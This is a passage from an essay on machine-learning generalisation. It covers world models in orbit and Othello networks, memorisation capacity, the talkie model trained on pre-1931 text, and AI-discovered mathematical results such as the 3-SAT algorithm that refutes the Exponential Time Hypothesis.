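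force = G × (mass of planet × mass of sun) / distance²

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force, using 1% of the true values for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. For five samples of systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One depended on a single mass and not on distance. When the researchers repeated the search with a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

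The result is good evidence that the fine-tuned network did not use Newton's law. But the network probably doesn't contain five strange laws of gravity either, since a search like this returns some formula even when the predictions follow no consistent rule.

The researchers also developed a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. Despite its name, it looks at how a network learns new tasks, not at its activations. For Othello, it works as follows:

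1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of games labelled by the board they lead to.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset.
3. Repeat with many sets of random labels, using a fresh copy each time.
4. Compare the copies' predictions for pairs of new games.

If the network relies on the board, each copy should make the same prediction for two games that lead to the same board, and often different predictions for games that lead to different boards. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer without this training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had not made the network more likely to use the board in new tasks. The trained network tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same moves, which makes sense because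 its original training rewarded only predicting moves.

This doesn't contradict the editing experiments. They show that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board to choose moves, while the inductive bias probe tests whether a network readily uses such a representation for other tasks. The score for telling boards apart is debatable, since a good learner might reasonably treat similar boards alike. However, across several kinds of network, those with better scores also did better on new tasks about the board, such as judging which player had more discs.

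In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbital network had failed. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols, as the numbers did in the addition table. Even after the network had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe could explain only about 86% of the variation in the coordinates. A network that can't represent distances accurately is unlikely to learn a law that depends on them.

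Liu and colleagues gave new networks the actual coordinates and added small random errors during training, so that the networks learned to cope with their own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's law needs only two, because over a short time step

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

and the acceleration depends on the current position. When a network could use only two positions, linear probes read the force from its activations almost perfectly, explaining 99.9% of the variation. When it could use 100, they explained about 90% for the force but 99.8% for the shape of the orbit. The second network appeared to fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue along it, as Kepler had done before Newton. It also predicted distant positions more accurately.

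Liu and colleagues describe this second method as curve-fitting that amounts to memorising the training distribution. That seems too harsh, because planets do move in ellipses and the network could fit one to an orbit it had never seen. But the ellipse applies to fewer situations than the law of gravity, and would fail if, for example, a passing star disturbed the planet. A network can therefore learn real structure that is not the most general structure behind the data.

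For Newton's law, Liu and colleagues used probes but didn't edit the force, so they haven't shown that the network uses it. They also chose two positions because they already knew the law, so people supplied the bias that led to the general rule, as they did for the networks that copy binary numbers or add a million digits.

### How much a network can memorise

When a model completes a familiar sentence, it may have memorised the sentence or predicted it from general patterns. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed this ambiguity by training models on random data. Such data contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model learns about them must be memorised.

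Morris and colleagues measured memorisation in bits. A symbol chosen at random from 64 carries 6 bits of information, because 2⁶ = 64. If a trained model gives the correct symbol a probability of one half, identifying the symbol takes only 1 more bit, so the model has memorised 5. As the team increased the amount of random data, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

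At that rate, a model with a billion weights can memorise 3.6 billion bits. If each token in ordinary text contains about 3 bits that general patterns can't predict, it can memorise 1.2 billion tokens. This is about 0.1% of a trillion-token training set, so the model could not do well on most of its training text by memorising it. It could still have memorised many individual passages, and the general patterns it relies on could be surface statistics.

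Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the method with random data on small transformers and got about 0.78 bits per weight. At these rates, the billion-weight model would hold 250 or about 100 megabytes.

Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise until they run out of capacity, and that generalisation begins at that point. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, disagree. They invented a language with 60 words in six categories of ten, and sentences of six words that follow a fixed order of categories, except that one category can come first or last. This gives two million possible sentences, so the number of bits needed to identify one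 is

- 35.4 for a model that knows nothing about the language (6 × log₂ 60)
- 20.9 for a model that knows the grammar and nothing else (log₂ 2,000,000)

If a model needs fewer than 20.9 bits for a training sentence, it must have memorised something about that sentence. Early in training, the number of bits fell together for training and unseen sentences until both were close to 20.9, so the models were generalising from the start. Later, the larger models needed fewer than 20.9 bits for training sentences but more than 20.9 for unseen ones. The smallest model stayed close to 20.9 for both.

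Wang and colleagues explain this geometrically. A network represents each word as a point in a space, with large empty regions between the points. In a second invented language, words from category M always came before words from N, and words from P before words from Q. Early in training, the network predicted an N word when given an artificial point near the M words, where there was no real word. As the point moved towards the P words, the prediction changed smoothly to Q. These empty regions allow a network to deal with something new. After hundreds of thousands more training steps, the largest network responded sensibly only at the exact positions of real words. Even at the centre of the M words, it gave N words a low probability.

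In the addition table, by contrast, the network memorised first and generalised much later, perhaps partly because the rule for addition is harder to find than the order of word categories. The results also fit Morris's account better than Wang and colleagues suggest, since the smallest network, which kept generalising, had the least room to memorise. Capacity seems to affect how much a network memorises, but that doesn't show that a network has to fill its capacity before it can generalise.

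*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) tries to separate memorised material from general abilities in a model's weights. It uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. The average loss curves sharply in directions that affect many kinds of text, and is nearly flat in directions that affect only a few memorised passages. Removing the weight components in the flatter directions made language models recite much less memorised text, while their general logical reasoning survived.

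However, arithmetic and factual recall got worse. In one example, the original model continued a list of numbers rising by ten with 038, 048, 058, 068. The edited model continued it with 039, 049, 059, 071, following the general pattern but getting details wrong. The models' arithmetic therefore seems to depend partly on the same specialised weights as memorised text, even though it also works on new sums. This fits the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku used memorised single-digit sums as part of a more general method.

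## Models trained on old text, and new discoveries by AI

When a chatbot answers a hard question correctly, it may be repeating an answer that someone else worked out and put on the web. Researchers can rule this out by training a model only on text written before anyone knew the answer, or by giving a model a problem that nobody has solved. They know roughly what a model trained on old text has learned from, but the existing models of this kind are weak. They can give unsolved problems to the strongest models, but developers keep those models' training data secret.

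### A model trained on text from before 1931

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a language model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

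They also tested whether models trained on old text could write programs in Python, a language that appeared about 60 years after their training cutoff. Each prompt included a few Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 tries at every problem. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code. The old-text models improved slowly but steadily with scale.

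Every correct program was either one simple line, such as one that added two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write a function to decode such messages. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But with 100 tries, the model may have made the right change to the encoder by luck. The safer conclusion is that a model can learn enough of an unfamiliar notation from a prompt to write very short programs in it.

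On standard tests, talkie scored lower on average than its modern twin. Some questions would have made no sense in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Models therefore seem to learn these general skills about as well from old text as from web text, while their factual knowledge depends much more on what the text covers.

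Some of the remaining gap probably comes from scanning errors. All of talkie's training text was transcribed from paper, and the scanning software made many mistakes. In *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, it turned "Emerald City" into "Emerald Cit4". In a separate experiment, models trained on scanned text achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. The gap between talkie and its twin therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training on a narrower range of text.

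### Checking that the future stayed out

Some later text also got into talkie's training data. An earlier version with 7 billion weights could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws he had signed. The 13-billion-weight version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in when a document is misdated or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Newer scanning software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

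The conversational version of talkie has another modern influence. Levine and colleagues first taught it to follow instructions using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used ratings from a Claude model to improve its answers. After this training, the smaller version wrote in the style of online list articles.

How much leakage matters depends on the test. Knowing about Roosevelt won't help a model write Python, but a single misdated physics textbook could ruin a test of whether a model can discover quantum mechanics.

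One way to check a model's training cutoff is to compare the probabilities it assigns to descriptions of events from different years. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 short descriptions from *The New York Times*. The model assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the probabilities stopped falling.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a model trained on classical Chinese, shows why such a rise doesn't prove that the cutoff is clean. In histories that recount events year by year, later years were also harder for other models trained on old text to predict, whether or not their training text stopped at 1840. One of those models had been trained on a collection that contained the test history. Later events may be harder to predict for other reasons, such as less familiar names and vocabulary.

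*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a smaller model, with 7.24 billion weights, and a test of it on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The results suggest that the 1913 cutoff affected what the model learned, but they can't rule out a few leaked documents. To rule those out for a particular discovery, researchers would have to search the training text for it.

### Asking an old model for relativity

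In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several teams have tried such experiments, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a newspaper report by the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) on an article in *Nature*.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He described observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the idea. In most cases it failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

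Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which helps to explain why gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Zahavy thinks that language models can't invent this starting point, but that deriving the theory from it is much easier. Hla's model had most of the starting point and still failed to derive the theory, which Zahavy considers feasible for a modern model. Its failure is therefore not evidence for his claim that language models can't invent the starting point.

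Hassabis's 1911 cutoff creates a similar problem. Einstein published the equivalence idea in 1907, so it could be in the model's training text. Producing general relativity would still be an extraordinary feat of reasoning, but it would not show that a model can come up with the equivalence idea by itself.

The failures so far may say more about the models than about their data. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations needed to train a language model is

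6 × number of weights × number of tokens

This gives about 2 × 10²² for talkie. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it needed roughly 15 times as much computation. GPT-3 did not discover new physics either, although its training text included twentieth-century physics.

Talkie's fine-tuning also taught it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, not to solve hard problems. Leading models get extensive reward training on problems with checkable answers. To test whether old text holds a model back, researchers would need to give similar training to a much larger old-text model. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would still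 be far weaker than today's best models.

A cheaper approach is to disguise a known discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms of their fields, then ask language models to solve them. The strongest models can be tested this way, but they may recognise a famous result even without its usual vocabulary. Whoever writes the puzzle also knows the answer and has already chosen the facts that matter, and choosing them may have been the hardest part of the original discovery.

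### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Unsolved problems avoid these difficulties, and in October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic solved one that had been open since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be met at once. Each condition involves three variables that can be true or false, for example "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". There are 2ⁿ possible settings for n variables, so trying them all for 100 variables takes about 10³⁰ steps.

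Much better methods might exist, but Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi's Exponential Time Hypothesis set a limit on them. It states that for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

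OpenAI's algorithm needs far fewer steps on sufficiently large problems. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, its running time is

2^(constant × n × log log n / √(log n))

The hypothesis is true only if the multiplier of n in the exponent stays above some fixed c. Here the multiplier shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, it is 1 for 65,536 variables, 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ variables and about 0.06 for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ variables.

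The algorithm therefore has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every setting unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions), far more than any computer could store. Fortnow notes that it also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The result is more informative about generalisation because the algorithm is impractical. It has no speed advantage on any example that fits in a computer, so nobody could have found it by running it on examples and noticing that it was fast. The model had to produce an argument about cases far beyond anything in its training data.

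Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16th without human input, after writing 14 million tokens (around 10 million words). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. According to a label on the paper's page, people understand "some parts" of the paper.

"Without human input" refers to the search for the algorithm. People had posed the question and written the mathematics the model drew on. The Anthropic paper's 92 references include work on satisfiability, tensor networks (a way of organising large calculations) and the octonions (an eight-dimensional number system). This range suggests that the model brought together material from distant parts of mathematics, though a list of references doesn't show how much each idea contributed.

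In May 2026, an AI system refuted a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the study of the orbit-predicting network, calls this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions and didn't just search through possibilities by brute force. But he adds that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and he doesn't put it in the same class as Einstein's discoveries.

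### What proof checkers and people add

The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. This check can catch errors in arguments that sound convincing. It doesn't show that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, so someone has to compare the two. Szeider did this for OpenAI's result and found the formal statement correct, although its bound on the running time is slightly weaker than the one in the paper.

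Translating a proof into Lean can take a surprising amount of work. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of a short classic proof about randomised algorithms. One step requires nᵏ × 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input. This is true for large n, but for k = 3 it fails when n is between 2 and 9, so short inputs need separate treatment. The proof also relies on computers being able to carry out a few simple operations on strings of 0s and 1s quickly. This is so obvious that Fortnow didn't mention it when he wrote about the proof in January 2025, but it is very complicated to prove in Lean.

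Fortnow gave his example to explain why one of OpenAI's other results had no Lean proof. The result is that if a program with very little memory can answer a yes-or-no question using random coin flips, another such program can answer it without them. OpenAI had released a Lean proof of this before Fortnow published his explanation.

That result was part of a collection that OpenAI released on October 6th. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372 major results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Finding the best solution to many optimisation problems takes too long, so people use methods that find a fairly good one. The conjecture implies that for a wide range of these problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method is as hard as solving 3-SAT exactly.

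The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson wrote the day after the release that almost nobody had understood any of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, told him the paper read like something by "someone who's on psychedelics" and referred to earlier work without explaining why.

In another post, *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow replies that people often write unclear proofs too, especially in early versions. In 1985, as a new graduate student, he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof by Johan Håstad. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He felt he really understood the result only years later, after helping to write a different proof.

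A Lean proof can leave mathematicians in the same position, certain that a theorem is true but unable to explain why. For 3-SAT, they began to work out the explanation within days. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs that give somewhat slower algorithms, and Computational Complexity recommends O'Donnell's paper to readers who want to understand the argument. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the result also has consequences for how fast one type of theoretical computer can simulate another. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a further simplification a month after the original announcements.

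At Anthropic, people therefore did little to find the core algorithm but a lot to make the result understandable. Models may still be able to explain proofs. Fortnow thinks Claude writes them up better than the unreleased OpenAI model does, and he suggests asking an AI for help when a proof is hard to follow.

### Whether the proofs were really new

A proof checker can confirm that a result is correct, but not that it is new. Leading developers don't release their training data, so outsiders can't search it for an earlier proof of the result or something close to one.

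This objection is serious for many claims about AI creativity, but weak here. Specialists had studied the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years and based a large body of work on it, so someone would almost certainly have noticed a published refutation. The objection is stronger for obscure problems. A solution may exist in an old paper that uses different terms, and a model trained on that paper could repeat it without any current expert recognising the source.

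Closed training data also prevent researchers from measuring how much a new proof differs from the closest material the model learned from. Experts can tell that a proof is new to mathematics, but an important step may have appeared in a paper on another subject. Voigt and colleagues could compare each program their network wrote with every program in its training set, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do this for the new proofs.

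Even so, these results refute the claim that systems built on language models can only repeat their training data. The training data could not have contained a known answer to the 3-SAT problem, and the proof is correct whatever its sources. If the model recombined existing ideas, as a critic can still say, then recombination can produce knowledge nobody had before.

The results don't refute Sutton's narrower claim, which is about pure imitation and already allows for systems that can test their ideas. Although a list of solved problems is good evidence of what the models can do, it doesn't show how many other problems they tried and failed to solve, so it is poor evidence of their reliability.

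### Ideas that no program can check

In all of these cases, people had already stated the problem precisely. A program can check a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but not whether the conjecture was worth proposing. New concepts are harder to judge because their value depends on what people can later do with them.

Max Planck had a formula that matched measurements of the radiation from hot objects before he could explain why it worked. Looking for an explanation led him to propose that energy comes in separate amounts. A system rewarded only for accurate predictions would have gained little from that search, since the formula already predicted the measurements well. Mullainathan suggests judging scientific AI systems partly by how simple their theories are and how much they explain. Those standards might favour an explanation like Planck's, but programs can't yet apply them as reliably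 as Lean checks a proof.

Experiments offer another check. Some groups are building systems in which an AI model plans experiments, robots carry them out, and the model uses the results to form new hypotheses. Such a system could detect a wrong prediction without human help. It would still have to choose which experiments were worth the time and money. In Evans's survey, automatic evaluators agreed only weakly with scientists about research ideas.

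Mathematics may also provide the first good evidence on whether models can produce new concepts. If mathematicians use an idea that first appeared in one of the AI proofs to solve other problems, the model will have contributed more than an answer to someone else's question. This would also partly answer Collins's objection that language models can't invent language that a scientific community adopts.
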